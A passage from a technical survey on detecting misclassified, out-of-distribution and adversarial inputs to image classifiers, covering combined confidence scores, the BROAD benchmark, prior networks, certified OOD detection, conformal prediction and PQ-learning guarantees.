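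Even these gains are hard to interpret, because a second threshold can never lower the best F1 on the data used to choose it. Even a random second score would do no harm, because one can set its threshold so low that every input passes, which leaves only the MSP. The same is true of DS-AURC, and of the AUROC that Franc and colleagues report for their pairs of scores, since they choose the best weight at each point of the curve.

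A fair test needs new data. Li, Sha and colleagues chose thresholds for a CIFAR-100 network using CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, then tested them with handwritten digits as the OOD data. The second score was ReAct, a variant of the energy score that first caps unusually large features.

| Scores used | F1 with the thresholds carried over | F1 with the best thresholds for digits |
|---|---|---|
| MSP alone | 24.4 | 27.2 |
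| ReAct alone | 24.9 | 30.3 |
| Both | 26.0 | 31.9 |

The pair still beat the better single score by 1.1 points. But it lost 5.9 points because the thresholds were set on the wrong kind of OOD data, so the choice of thresholds mattered much more than the second score. This result comes from one network and one change of OOD data, and the size of the loss may differ elsewhere.

Better training also helped more than adding a second score when the new classes were near ones. Li, Sha and colleagues developed a training recipe that blends and distorts the training images, favors solutions that are stable under small changes to the weights, and averages the weights over time. On CIFAR-100, it raised the F1 of the MSP alone from 67.4 to 70.7 with near new classes and from 57.0 to 61.4 with far ones. Part of this gain came from higher accuracy, which rose from 77.3% to 81.7%.

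### What features add to the MSP on known classes

A second score could also improve the estimate of e. The MSP reduces hundreds of features to a single number, so it discards information. For a vision transformer with 768 features, a small change in any of 767 independent directions leaves the MSP practically unchanged. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* examines which parts of this discarded information help find errors on shifted images of known classes.

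Most feature distances add almost nothing to the MSP. In one comparison, measuring an image's distance from training images of its predicted class, instead of from all training images, raised the AUROC for finding errors by 5.6 percentage points. When the distance was combined with the MSP, the advantage shrank to about 0.2 points. This is probably because training concentrates the differences between classes in the directions that the last layer uses. A distance dominated by those directions mostly measures how clearly an image belongs to its class, which the MSP already measures.

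The part that does add something lies outside the main directions of variation. The paper's detector, CANARY, uses it as follows:

1. Find the 512 directions along which the features of correctly classified training images vary most, and remove them. For the vision transformer, this leaves a residual with 256 dimensions.
2. For a new image, measure the distance from its residual to the 100th nearest one among training images of the predicted class.
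3. Convert the distance and the MSP into percentiles among correctly classified validation images, so that both are on the same scale and a low percentile is suspicious.
4. Combine the percentiles as (MSP percentile)^w × (distance percentile)^(1 − w), with w chosen on ordinary validation images.

With w = 0.9, an image at the 50th percentile on both measures scores 0.50. If its residual is instead at the 1st percentile, the score drops to 0.34.

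The main test used five ImageNet networks, each on 77 sets of shifted images. Measured by excess AURC, CANARY matched or improved on the MSP in 382 of the 385 cases, and its shortfall in the other three was within the random variation between runs. SIRC with the residual matched or improved on the MSP in 289 cases. The table gives the average excess AURC, multiplied by 1,000, for three of the networks.

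| Network | MSP | SIRC with residual | CANARY |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 58.2 | 60.1 | 57.8 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 61.4 | 59.3 | 56.9 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 87.5 | 83.1 | 78.0 |

The gain is largest where the MSP is weakest. For ViT-B/16, the gain is less than 1%. The weight on the MSP is as high as 0.95 for some networks, so for them CANARY is nearly identical to the MSP and could hardly do much worse. Of the 385 cases, 375 are artificial corruptions such as blur and noise at different strengths, so the cases are less varied than they may first appear. The gains were larger on natural shifts.

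None of the tests included new classes. CANARY can't detect an image whose features are typical of the wrong class, and the cat–dog network may give a fox features typical of a cat or dog.

### When a second score does harm

In *ShiftGuard*, combining scores made detection clearly worse. The paper uses a CIFAR-10 network and ordinary test images, 708 of which the network misclassified. A logistic regression, fitted on 1,000 labeled images, combines the MSP, the entropy of the network's probabilities, and a simple distance between an image's features and the average features for its predicted class.

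| Score | AUROC for finding errors | Errors among the 5,000 most trusted answers |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.923 | 8 |
| MSP and entropy | 0.924 | 8 |
| Distance | 0.822 | 48 |
| All three | 0.881 | 34 |

Misclassified images were farther from the class average, so the distance carries information. But adding it more than quadrupled the errors among the most trusted answers. It also reduced the share of answers the system could accept under a guaranteed error limit of 5%, from about 85% to 81%.

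One suggested explanation is that the MSP is extremely close to 1 for most images, so tiny differences in it help to rank the answers, and adding a noisy distance on a comparable scale scrambles the order. The logistic regression doesn't prevent this because it is fitted to predict the probability of an error, not to rank errors. The paper doesn't test this explanation, but it fits CANARY's better result. CANARY spreads out the MSP values by converting them to percentiles, and it chooses the weight by how well the combined score ranks errors, so a poor second score gets little weight. ShiftGuard's result comes from one training run with a deliberately simple distance, so it suggests that scores should be combined carefully but isn't evidence against all distances.

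### Where the studies agree

All three 2026 studies found, as Jaeger and colleagues had, that the MSP is hard to beat at finding errors on known classes. In *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) found much the same for networks that recognize actions from video and motion data. On three of their four data sets, the MSP had a clearly lower AURC than the energy score, and on the fourth the two were about equal. The MSP does well here because r is zero when every input belongs to a known class, so the optimal rule depends only on e, which the MSP estimates directly.

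The studies seem to disagree about the Mahalanobis distance, but only one of them mixed in new classes. In that study, the ImageNet tests by Li, Sha and colleagues, the distance lowered AURC more than any other second score. *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, which did not mix in new classes, treats such distances as redundant. A distance that carries little information about e can still carry some about r. Whether it is worth adding depends on how many OOD inputs arrive and how unusual their features are.

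## Whether uncertainty and unfamiliarity scores catch adversarial inputs

The optimal rule for mixed inputs combines the chance of an error with the odds that the input is OOD. A detector has to estimate both, so an attacker can get past it by making the estimates too low, even if the rule itself is optimal. For example, if a classifier assigns 99% probability to "dog" for a slightly altered photo of a cat, and the photo's features look ordinary, both estimates will be low and the detector will accept the photo.

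A single detector for OOD and adversarial inputs would still be useful. Karunanayake and colleagues argue that one defense needs fewer resources to run and is easier to maintain than two, and they cite a security principle that simple mechanisms are the easiest to secure. They also suggest that the two kinds of input may share patterns, so work on one could help with the other.

### The Mahalanobis distance at several layers

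Lee and colleagues made the best-known early attempt. They computed the Mahalanobis distance after each of several blocks of layers, not just at the last one, and added the results:

score = Σ α × (negative squared distance to the nearest class average at that layer)

Logistic regression chooses a weight α for each layer, using a sample of inputs to keep and inputs to flag. Layers that don't help to separate the two groups get weights near zero. Earlier layers were often better than the last one at revealing attacked images and some kinds of OOD image.

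The table shows the AUROC for a CIFAR-10 network. FGSM changes all pixel values in one step, BIM takes several smaller steps, and DeepFool looks for a small change that just moves the input across a decision boundary.

| Attack | Weights fitted on the same attack | Weights fitted on FGSM only |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| BIM | 0.996 | 0.989 |
| DeepFool | 0.916 | 0.781 |
| CW | 0.958 | 0.939 |

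For OOD detection, Lee and colleagues refitted the weights using 1,000 familiar images and 1,000 from the OOD collection. Users rarely have such a sample, so the researchers also tried weights fitted on familiar images and FGSM attacks. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and house numbers as the OOD data, this lowered the AUROC only from 0.991 to 0.955. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, the AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.844, so weights fitted on attacked images don't always work well for detecting images of new classes.

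Their method therefore produces a different detector for each task. It also needs examples of the inputs it should flag, and all four attacks in the table are fixed.

### Why mutual information might reveal an attack

Uncertainty measures don't need adversarial examples for training. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, start from the hypothesis that natural images occupy a thin region of the space of all possible images, and that attacks push an image out of that region. The network has no training data outside the region, so its epistemic uncertainty should be high there.

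Mutual information, the part of total entropy that reflects epistemic uncertainty, is a better candidate for detecting adversarial inputs than total entropy, which is also high for ambiguous photos.

An attack tends to lower both entropy and mutual information. It raises the probability of a wrong class, which reduces the entropy, and mutual information can never exceed entropy. If the average prediction is 99% "dog", the entropy is 0.056, so the mutual information is at most 0.056.

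Smith and Gal tested both measures on a network that classifies photos as cats or dogs, using Monte Carlo dropout to sample its predictions. They treated clean photos and photos with random noise as the inputs to keep. MIM is a stronger variant of BIM.

| Attack | Entropy, plain network | Entropy, dropout | Mutual information, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.439 | 0.426 | 0.557 |
| BIM | 0.322 | 0.071 | 0.728 |
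| MIM | 0.347 | 0.048 | 0.657 |

Only mutual information detects adversarial inputs better than chance, and only slightly. For FGSM attacks, even that advantage disappears if one counts only those that changed the network's answer.

The entropy figures for BIM and MIM are so low because the network was more certain about attacked photos than about clean ones. A detector that flagged unusually certain predictions would have had an AUROC of about 0.93 for BIM, well above that of mutual information. But an attacker could evade it by stopping the attack when the network's confidence reached an ordinary level. The detector would also accept the photo of the puppy from behind, which a detector of ordinary mistakes should flag because the network is unsure about it.

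Smith and Gal attribute part of the problem to dropout, which samples only networks that are similar to one another. They used an autoencoder to map handwritten digits onto a plane, turned points across the plane back into images, and measured the network's uncertainty on each image. They found "holes" where the images were nonsense but the network was confident, including one it labeled as a 2. Combining several dropout networks trained from different starting points filled some of the holes, but they didn't test whether this also improved attack detection.

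### Prior networks

A network can be trained to give high uncertainty on the inputs that warrant it. Andrey Malinin and Mark Gales introduced one such network, the prior network, in 2018. It belongs to the same family as evidential networks and outputs a positive number for each class. The probability of a class is its number divided by the total of all the numbers. That total, called the precision, measures the network's confidence in those probabilities.

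The table shows possible training targets for a cat–dog network, using settings that Malinin and Gales give as examples.

| Photo | Target for cat, dog | Probability of "cat" | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat | 101, 1 | 99% | 102 |
| Airplane | 1, 1 | 50% | 2 |
| Cat with an adversarial change | 2, 1 | 67% | 3 |

With these targets, the network should classify the altered cat correctly and signal that something is wrong. The numbers are the exponentials of the logits, so the precision measures the same thing as the energy score. Here, though, the training targets fix the overall size of the logits.

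Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, argue that using a prior network makes an attack harder. An attacker can evade a detector based on softmax confidence just by getting the differences between the logits right, but against a prior network the attacker must change the predicted class while also keeping the overall size of the logits normal.

The joint success rate counts an attack only if it changes the network's answer and evades the detector. The detector's threshold is set so that this rate equals the share of clean images wrongly flagged. On CIFAR-10, fixed iterative attacks had joint success rates above 90% against both a plain network and Monte Carlo dropout. The highest rate was about 80% against a prior network trained with CIFAR-100 images as outliers, and 15% when the outliers also included FGSM attacks.

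Adaptive attacks of up to 100 steps lowered the prior networks' AUROC by only about 0.1. Malinin and Gales concluded that with suitable uncertainty measures, adversarial attacks "are not a great security concern", but they called for tests with stronger attacks.

Malinin and Gales (2019) ran such tests in *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks*, after correcting a flaw in the training. Suppose people label a certain kind of photo "cat" half the time and "dog" the other half. The original loss pulls the network toward two incompatible targets, (101, 1) and (1, 101), so it outputs a low precision, as if the photo were unfamiliar. The new loss pulls it toward the average of the targets, (51, 51), which means 50/50 with a high precision. This change lowered the error rate on CIFAR-10 from 14.7% to 7.5%.

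The 2019 tests ran attacks for up to 1,000 steps and let each pixel value change by up to 30 on a scale of 0 to 255. On CIFAR-10, the joint success rate reached 0.25 against the prior network and 0.5, the maximum in this test, against the other networks. The prior network did better, but at the threshold where the rate is 0.25, it flags a quarter of clean photos and still misses a quarter of attacks. Its advantage was smaller on CIFAR-100. Malinin and Gales also found that the type of adaptive attack they had used on prior networks in 2018 was weaker than a simpler one, so the 2018 results were probably too favorable.

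*Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues, 2020) tested four networks of this family, including a prior network that had not seen attacked images in training. It measured detection by the area under the precision-recall curve, where guessing scores 0.5 if there are as many clean images as attacked ones. On CIFAR-10, no network scored above 0.67 at any attack strength, and all four scored below 0.5 when the L2 limit was 1 or more. The attack was fixed and aimed only at the predicted class. Two of the networks detected weaker one-step attacks more easily, which may explain some of the earlier optimism.

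Adding attacked images to the training data made the predicted classes more robust but didn't improve detection. Kopetzki and colleagues consider robustness a better goal than detection, because a small change that means nothing to a person should affect neither the prediction nor its uncertainty. The 2019 prior network, by contrast, is meant to become uncertain about an attacked image even when it classifies the image correctly.

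### Five kinds of shift

All these tests use only one or two kinds of unusual input. Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues (2023), in *Expecting The Unexpected*, built a broader benchmark called BROAD, with ImageNet as the familiar data and twelve test collections of five kinds:

- New classes: three collections, including iNaturalist.
- Adversarial inputs: images from two attacks, PGD and AutoAttack, each aimed once at a ResNet-50 and once at a vision transformer. Both networks then classify all of them, so half the attacks on each network were made for the other one.
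- Synthetic images: pictures of ImageNet classes from two image generators.
- Corruptions: blur, noise, snow and excess brightness, all at the highest strength.
- Several labels: 2,000 photos in which at least two ImageNet classes take up much of the picture, such as a banana next to a laptop.

The detectors use no OOD examples, so the all-layer Mahalanobis score weights every layer equally, unlike the version by Lee and colleagues. The table shows the AUROC for telling each kind of shifted image from ordinary ones, whether or not the network classified it correctly.

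| Score and network | New classes | Adversarial | Synthetic | Corrupted | Several labels | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Vision transformer* | | | | | | |
| MSP | 0.906 | 0.585 | 0.648 | 0.786 | 0.719 | 0.729 |
| ViM | 0.958 | 0.569 | 0.610 | 0.798 | 0.685 | 0.724 |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 0.974 | 0.748 | 0.690 | 0.833 | 0.634 | 0.776 |
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 0.892 | 0.856 | 0.725 | 0.956 | 0.261 | 0.738 |
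| Ensemble of scores | 0.950 | 0.827 | 0.785 | 0.928 | 0.733 | 0.844 |
| *ResNet-50* | | | | | | |
| MSP | 0.673 | 0.612 | 0.556 | 0.867 | 0.675 | 0.677 |
| ViM | 0.816 | 0.629 | 0.533 | 0.870 | 0.490 | 0.668 |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 0.723 | 0.689 | 0.554 | 0.752 | 0.389 | 0.622 |
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 0.727 | 0.715 | 0.609 | 0.894 | 0.300 | 0.649 |
| Ensemble of scores | 0.804 | 0.752 | 0.624 | 0.906 | 0.608 | 0.739 |

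Every existing method did poorly on at least one kind of shift. On the vision transformer, ViM was excellent on new classes but only slightly better than guessing on adversarial inputs. The all-layer Mahalanobis score was far better on adversarial inputs, but it usually ranked a photo with several labels as more ordinary than a typical ImageNet photo. The order of the methods also depended on the network. The last-layer Mahalanobis distance had the best average of the existing methods on the vision transformer but one of the worst on ResNet-50.

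### A likely explanation

The average for adversarial inputs combines very different results for different attacks. When PGD targeted the vision transformer directly, the network's accuracy fell below 1%, and the AUROC was 0.266 for the MSP, 0.252 for the energy score and 0.267 for ViM. By these scores, the attacked images generally appeared more trustworthy than clean ones. PGD keeps increasing the loss even after the network's answer has changed, which tends to push the logit of a wrong class far above the others and bring the MSP close to 1. ViM adds a measure of unusual features to the energy score, but a very low energy can outweigh it.

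On the same images, the all-layer Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.785. The attack is optimized to produce a certain output, not to keep the intermediate features normal, so those features can still reveal the attack. An adaptive attacker would try to keep them normal too, but none of the attacks in BROAD was designed to evade a detector.

Photos with several labels have the opposite effect. The classifier splits its probability between, say, a banana and a laptop, which lowers the MSP. But the textures and shapes in the photo are all familiar, so feature distances have little to detect. This would explain an AUROC near 0.5, but not one of 0.261. Photos from the same source that contain just one of the classes scored 0.467, so the low figure seems to be connected with having several objects in the photo. On the vision transformer, the distances at the first block and the last layer each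 scored 0.634, so the reversal must come from the layers in between, though it isn't clear why.

### Combining the scores

Guille-Escuret and colleagues' remedy was to model how several scores behave together on familiar images:

1. Choose about eight scores that are not too strongly correlated, such as the MSP, the Mahalanobis distances and, for ResNet-50, ViM.
2. Compute them for held-out ImageNet images that the network classifies correctly.
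3. Fit a mixture of ten bell-shaped distributions to the resulting lists of numbers.
4. Flag a new image if its own list has a low density under this mixture.

Such a model can detect unusual combinations of ordinary values. Suppose many familiar photos have a high MSP and many have a large feature distance, but hardly any have both. A confident prediction with a large distance would then be suspicious, although neither value is unusual by itself. An attacked image may well have this combination.

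On the vision transformer, the ensemble raised the average AUROC from 0.776 for the best single score to 0.844. On ResNet-50 the gain was smaller, from 0.719 to 0.739. The ensemble was rarely the best method for one kind of shift, but it avoided the worst failures. It needs 10 to 14 times as much computation as just classifying the image, which weakens the argument that a single detector is simpler. A faster version adds about a quarter or less to the computation and has an average AUROC of 0.827 on the vision transformer and 0.723 on ResNet-50.

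### Detecting shifts and detecting errors

Guille-Escuret and colleagues repeated the adversarial and corruption tests with a different goal, detecting errors caused by the shift. The methods ranked much as before. On adversarial inputs to the vision transformer, for instance, the AUROC rose from 0.585 to 0.703 for the MSP and from 0.856 to 0.894 for the all-layer Mahalanobis score. They conclude that there may be no need to sacrifice one goal for the other.

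The design of the test makes this agreement likely. A score must flag shifted images that the network misclassifies and keep unshifted images that it classifies correctly. A score that detects blur perfectly would have an AUROC of 1 even if it contained no information about errors. The test leaves out the blurred images that the network classifies correctly, where the outlier and failure labels disagree.

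On ordinary ImageNet photos, the all-layer Mahalanobis score, which was the best at detecting attacks, was almost useless for finding the vision transformer's mistakes. Its AUROC was 0.549, compared with 0.892 for the MSP. The ensemble's added protection against other shifts made it worse than the MSP at this task, with an AUROC of 0.826.

BROAD thus joins the few studies that cover misclassified, OOD and adversarial inputs, though it tests them separately.

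### Attacks on the classifier and attacks on the detector

The attacks in BROAD try to fool the classifier. An attacker may instead want to fool the OOD detector, for example to get a new type of malware past a system that rejects unfamiliar programs. Karunanayake and colleagues divide research on the overlap between OOD and adversarial inputs into two areas. Robust OOD detection deals with attacks on the detector, while unified robustness covers methods that handle both attacks on the classifier and unaltered OOD inputs.

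| Input | Target of the attack | Goal in robust OOD detection | Goal in unified robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane, unaltered | none | reject | reject |
| Airplane, altered to seem familiar | detector | reject | not covered |
| Cat, altered to seem unfamiliar | detector | accept | not covered |
| Cat, altered to get the label "dog" | classifier | not covered | classify correctly or flag |

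Success at one task doesn't imply success at the other. A detector that rejects every altered airplane might still accept the altered cat in the last row, because a cat belongs to a known class. The third row matters to a user who needs the system to stay available, because an attacker who makes ordinary photos seem unfamiliar can make the detector reject nearly everything.

Scores that work well on unaltered OOD images can fail badly when someone alters the images to seem familiar. Kopetzki and colleagues tested this with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and photos of house numbers as the OOD data. For the network that had separated the two best, the area under the precision-recall curve fell from 0.83 to 0.21 when changes to each image were limited to an L2 norm of 0.5. Karunanayake and colleagues describe work by Stanislav Fort and colleagues in which a simple one-step attack lowered the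 AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by about 57%.

Most defenses train on altered outliers. In ATOM, by Jiefeng Chen and colleagues, the network has an extra class for OOD inputs. Before each round of training, the method scores a random sample of outliers, selects ones that the current network separates poorly from familiar images, and alters half of these to make them harder to separate. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the AUROC was 0.889 against attacks of up to 8/255.

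This protection is fairly specific to the type of change. Sangwoong Yoon and colleagues later searched for difficult OOD images by other means, including rotations, color changes and a generative model. ATOM's AUROC on the images they found was only 0.694.

### Certified OOD detection

Certified defenses, which come with a proof, also exist for OOD detection. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) derived an upper bound on a network's confidence on any image within L∞ distance ε of a given OOD image.

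Interval bound propagation passes ranges of values through the network instead of single values. Suppose a unit computes 2a − b, where pixel a can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 and pixel b from 0.1 to 0.3. Its output must lie between 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5 and 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1. The next layer takes such ranges as its input, and the process repeats up to the logits.

If the logit for "cat" must lie between −0.1 and 0.3 and the logit for "dog" between 0 and 0.4, the highest possible softmax probability is 0.62, for "dog" when its logit is 0.4 and the logit for "cat" is −0.1. A detector that accepts only photos with a top probability above 0.7 will therefore reject every altered version of this airplane photo.

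The ranges are usually wider than necessary, because the method treats the values in a layer as if they could all reach their worst cases at once. In an ordinary network, the ranges soon become too wide to prove anything. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore included the bound in training, so the network learned to keep the provable upper limit on its confidence low for outliers.

This restricts what the network can learn, and the guarantees are modest. Karunanayake and colleagues list a guaranteed AUROC of 0.678 for a CIFAR-10 network at ε = 0.01, about a third of the usual 8/255. The strongest attack tried lowered the AUROC to 0.686, so the proof was nearly as tight as possible. (Another row of their table gives a guarantee higher than the result under attack, which is impossible, so the exact figures need some caution.)

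Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2022) reduced the loss of accuracy by moving the guarantee into a separate network, trained with interval bounds, that only separates familiar images from outliers. The classifier itself can then be an ordinary one, which keeps its accuracy on familiar images high. The combined confidence is p × q + (1 − p)/K, the formula for outlier exposure, where p is the chance that the input is familiar, q is the classifier's top probability and K is the number of classes. If the interval bounds guarantee that p is at most 0.1 for every altered version of an image, then with ten classes the combined confidence can't exceed 0.1 + 0.9/10 = 0.19, even if q is 1.

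Both guarantees apply to small changes to the particular OOD images that someone has checked. They don't cover a new type of object, a rotation, or a photo of a cat altered to get the label "dog".

Kopetzki and colleagues also certified decisions about familiar images, using randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes the detector's most common decision. If the majority is large enough, one can prove with high confidence that no change to the image below a certain L2 size will reverse that decision. The table shows the share of images with a certified correct decision for four ordinarily trained networks at the lowest noise level.

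| Network | CIFAR-10 images certified as familiar | House numbers certified as OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Prior network | 83.2% | 3.7% |
| Distilled ensemble | 63.7% | 27.9% |
| Evidential network | 53.2% | 54.9% |
| Posterior network | 23.6% | 99.3% |

No network did well on both. The method certifies that a verdict is stable, even if the verdict is wrong. For the posterior network, which estimates the density of its training features, 75% of familiar images had a certified but wrong verdict of "OOD". Training on noisy images raised both shares for the distilled ensemble and the evidential network, but it left the prior network with certified correct verdicts on only 1.5% of familiar images.

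## What can be guaranteed when the origin of inputs is unknown

Certificates such as those from randomized smoothing cover one image at a time. Learning theorists have also proved guarantees that limit how often a system errs over a whole stream of inputs. Each guarantee depends on one of three assumptions about where the inputs come from, which match those of the three fields: test inputs come from the same source as the labeled data, some of them come from a fixed but unknown distribution, or an opponent chooses them. The guarantees against an opponent are in some ways the strongest, even though they assume the least about the inputs, because the learner is given extra information.

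### Inputs from the same source

Conformal prediction outputs a set of classes for each input and bounds how often the set misses the true class. It works as follows:

1. Choose a score that is high when a class fits an image badly, such as 1 minus the probability the network gives to that class.
2. Compute this score for the true class of each image in a labeled calibration set, which the network did not train on.
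3. Sort the scores and choose a cut-off. With 999 calibration images and a target error rate of 10%, the cut-off is the 900th smallest score.
4. For a new image, output every class whose score is at or below the cut-off.

Suppose the cut-off is 0.6. If the cat–dog network gives a photo 88% for "cat", the scores are 0.12 for "cat" and 0.88 for "dog", so the set contains only "cat". If it gives 55% for "dog" and 45% for "cat", both scores are below 0.6 and the set contains both classes, which amounts to declining to answer.

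If the new image has the same source as the calibration images, the score of its true class is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900, in which case the set contains the true class. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that the technique needs no assumptions about the model and only minimal ones about the data. The 90% guarantee therefore holds even for a bad network, though its sets will be large and uninformative.

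The 90% is an average over all images. Suppose nine in ten photos are clear and the rest show an animal from behind. The sets still meet the target if they contain the true class for 95% of the clear photos and only 45% of the others. A user would prefer a 90% guarantee for each input, but *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) cites proofs that this is impossible for arbitrary continuous distributions. The error rate can also be higher among the photos that the user acts on. A set that contains both classes is never wrong, so if 20% of the sets contain both, an overall error rate of 10% means an error rate of 12.5% among the rest.

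The coverage guarantee no longer holds when the data distribution shifts. If a tenth of the inputs are foxes, whose true class no prediction set can contain, coverage falls from 90% to 81%. If a new camera pushes 30% of the true-class scores above the cut-off, coverage falls to 70%, and the procedure does not detect the drop. In general, coverage can fall by as much as the total variation distance between the old and new distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two assign to the same event.

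The same counting argument applies to an unfamiliarity score. If the threshold is set at the 900th smallest score among 999 familiar images, at most 10% of new familiar images will cause a false alarm, on average. But this doesn't limit how many foxes go undetected, because the ranking included no foxes.

### Foreign inputs from an unknown distribution

We can bound the number of out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs a detector misses only if we restrict what those inputs can be. Franc and colleagues proved that no algorithm can learn the best detector from in-distribution data alone if the OOD inputs could be anything. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, an extended version of their 2022 conference paper, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) asked which restrictions would make learning the best detector possible.

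They start from a set of possible pairings of a familiar distribution with an OOD one. They call OOD detection learnable for this set if some algorithm gets arbitrarily close to the performance of the best available detector as the amount of familiar data grows, at a rate that holds for every pairing. The algorithm sees no OOD data and doesn't know what share of the inputs will be OOD.

When familiar and OOD inputs overlap, it can be impossible to learn from familiar inputs alone which detector makes the fewest errors. Suppose 10% of the familiar photos are so blurry that they look exactly like half of the OOD photos. A detector that accepts these blurry photos also accepts half of the OOD inputs, while one that rejects them also rejects a tenth of the familiar inputs. If 10% of all inputs are OOD, accepting causes errors on 5% of inputs and rejecting causes errors on 9%. If half are OOD,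 accepting causes errors on 25% and rejecting on 5%. The better choice depends on the share of inputs that are OOD, which the training photos don't reveal, however many there are.

The AUROC does not depend on this share, but Fang and colleagues proved that overlap can prevent learning by that measure too. Li and colleagues' example against density scores, in which each input is a single number, shows why. The ranking that works best when OOD inputs lie mostly above the familiar ones does far worse than guessing when OOD inputs lie mostly below them, and the familiar data is the same in both cases.

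Removing the overlap is not always enough. For detectors built from fully connected networks, in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer, Fang and colleagues proved that OOD detection without overlap is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. When there are few possible inputs, a detector can reject everything it has not seen before. For example, a grid of four black-or-white pixels has only 16 possible images, so after 1,000 familiar examples, the chance that the next familiar image is new is at most 0.6%. The number of possible images in the CIFAR-10 format is also finite, but it has about 7,400 digits, and no data set could come close to covering them.

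The theoretical results are more encouraging when the range of possible inputs is limited. Fang and colleagues conclude that OOD detection is learnable for images when the OOD images clearly differ from familiar ones in both content and style. This is the far OOD case, where existing scores already do best. Fang and colleagues also advise against expecting any one algorithm to work everywhere.

A follow-up, *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025), separates uniform from non-uniform learnability. Uniform learnability requires one sample size that is enough for every distribution in the set, while non-uniform learnability lets the sample size depend on the distribution. Some problems are learnable only in the non-uniform sense, so a user facing one could not work out in advance how many photos to collect.

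### Inputs chosen by an opponent

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, let the learner see the unlabeled test inputs before it decides which ones to reject. They also changed what counts as success. Their model, PQ learning, takes its name from a training distribution P and a test distribution Q, which can be any two distributions. The learner has to keep two rates low:

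- the share of inputs from Q that it accepts and misclassifies
- the share of inputs from P that it rejects

The guarantees set no limit on how many inputs from the test distribution Q are rejected, because rejecting everything is the right policy if Q contains only foreign inputs. But the rejection rate on Q can exceed the rate on the training distribution P by at most the total variation distance between P and Q, so a small shift causes few extra rejections.

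The model assumes that each input has one correct label out of two, and that some classifier in a known class gets every label right, in training and in the test. Given that, their algorithm, Rejectron, is short:

1. Train a classifier h that makes no errors on the training data.
2. Search the class for another classifier that agrees with h on all the training data but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the test inputs, counting only those not yet rejected.
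3. If there is one, reject every input on which the two disagree, and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

Suppose each photo is represented by a single number, and each classifier in the class is a threshold that labels photos below it as cats and photos above it as dogs. The training cats all lie below 3 and the training dogs above 7, and h puts the threshold at 5. A threshold at 7 fits the training data just as well. If 20 of 100 test photos lie between 5 and 7, the two classifiers disagree on 20% of the test photos. With ε at 5%, the algorithm rejects that whole interval. If only one photo lies there, the algorithm accepts it, even though h may mislabel it, because one error in 100 is within the limit.

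The error bound holds because the correct classifier is a candidate in step 2. It agrees with h on the training data, so if h were wrong on more than a share ε of the accepted test inputs, the search would have continued. The rejection bound holds because a region with a simple shape that contains none of the many training inputs is unlikely to contain many new inputs from the same source. The algorithm never rejects a training input, and the rejected region is fairly simple because each round removes more than a share ε of the test inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds.

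The exact bound depends on the VC dimension d of the class, the largest number of inputs that its classifiers can label in every possible way. For thresholds, d is 1, since no threshold can call the lower of two numbers a dog and the higher one a cat. With n training inputs and n test inputs, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that with probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate on Q is at most 2ε and the rejection rate on P at most ε, where

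ε = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n

For d = 10, a million inputs of each kind and δ = 1%, ε is about 0.034, so the bounds are 6.8% for errors and 3.4% for rejections. Halving these bounds takes roughly four times as much data, compared with roughly twice as much in ordinary learning, where P and Q are the same. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that for some classes no algorithm can avoid this slower rate.

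A version of the theorem covers a white-box opponent who knows the training data, the classifier and the algorithm, and who may replace any test input with anything at all. The changes need not be small, as they must be for certified OOD detection. The learner can afford this because it chooses what to reject after the opponent has committed to a test set. (Tramèr's reduction doesn't apply here, because it concerns detectors that judge each input alone.)

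An opponent who has found one mistake can normally repeat it indefinitely, but the repetition can be detected when inputs are examined as a batch. To test this, Goldwasser and colleagues trained networks on eight lowercase handwritten letters. Half of each test set consisted of familiar letters, and the other half was either capital letters or thousands of near-copies of a few letters that a classifier had misread. SelectiveNet, which sets its rejection rule without seeing test inputs, rejected 46% of the set with capitals but only 24% of the set with repeated mistakes, hardly more than the 21% it rejected of familiar letters. A simplified form of Goldwasser and colleagues' method trains a second classifier to tell test inputs from training inputs, much as Narasimhan and colleagues later did. With a suitable threshold, it kept both errors and needless rejections low on both sets.

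Label noise makes the guarantee much weaker. If the best classifier in the class has an error rate of η on both distributions, no algorithm can guarantee that both rates stay below √(η/8). If that classifier is right 98% of the time, this bound is 5%.

### Accepting or rejecting a whole test set

Rejectron relies on a subroutine that finds the classifier with the fewest errors on any given data, and for many simple classes no fast algorithm for this is known. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, looked for an easier task. Their learner either rejects the whole test set or accepts it and outputs a classifier. With high probability, the classifier must have a low error rate on the test distribution if the learner accepts, and the learner must accept if the training and test distributions are identical, though it may still reject a harmless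 shift.

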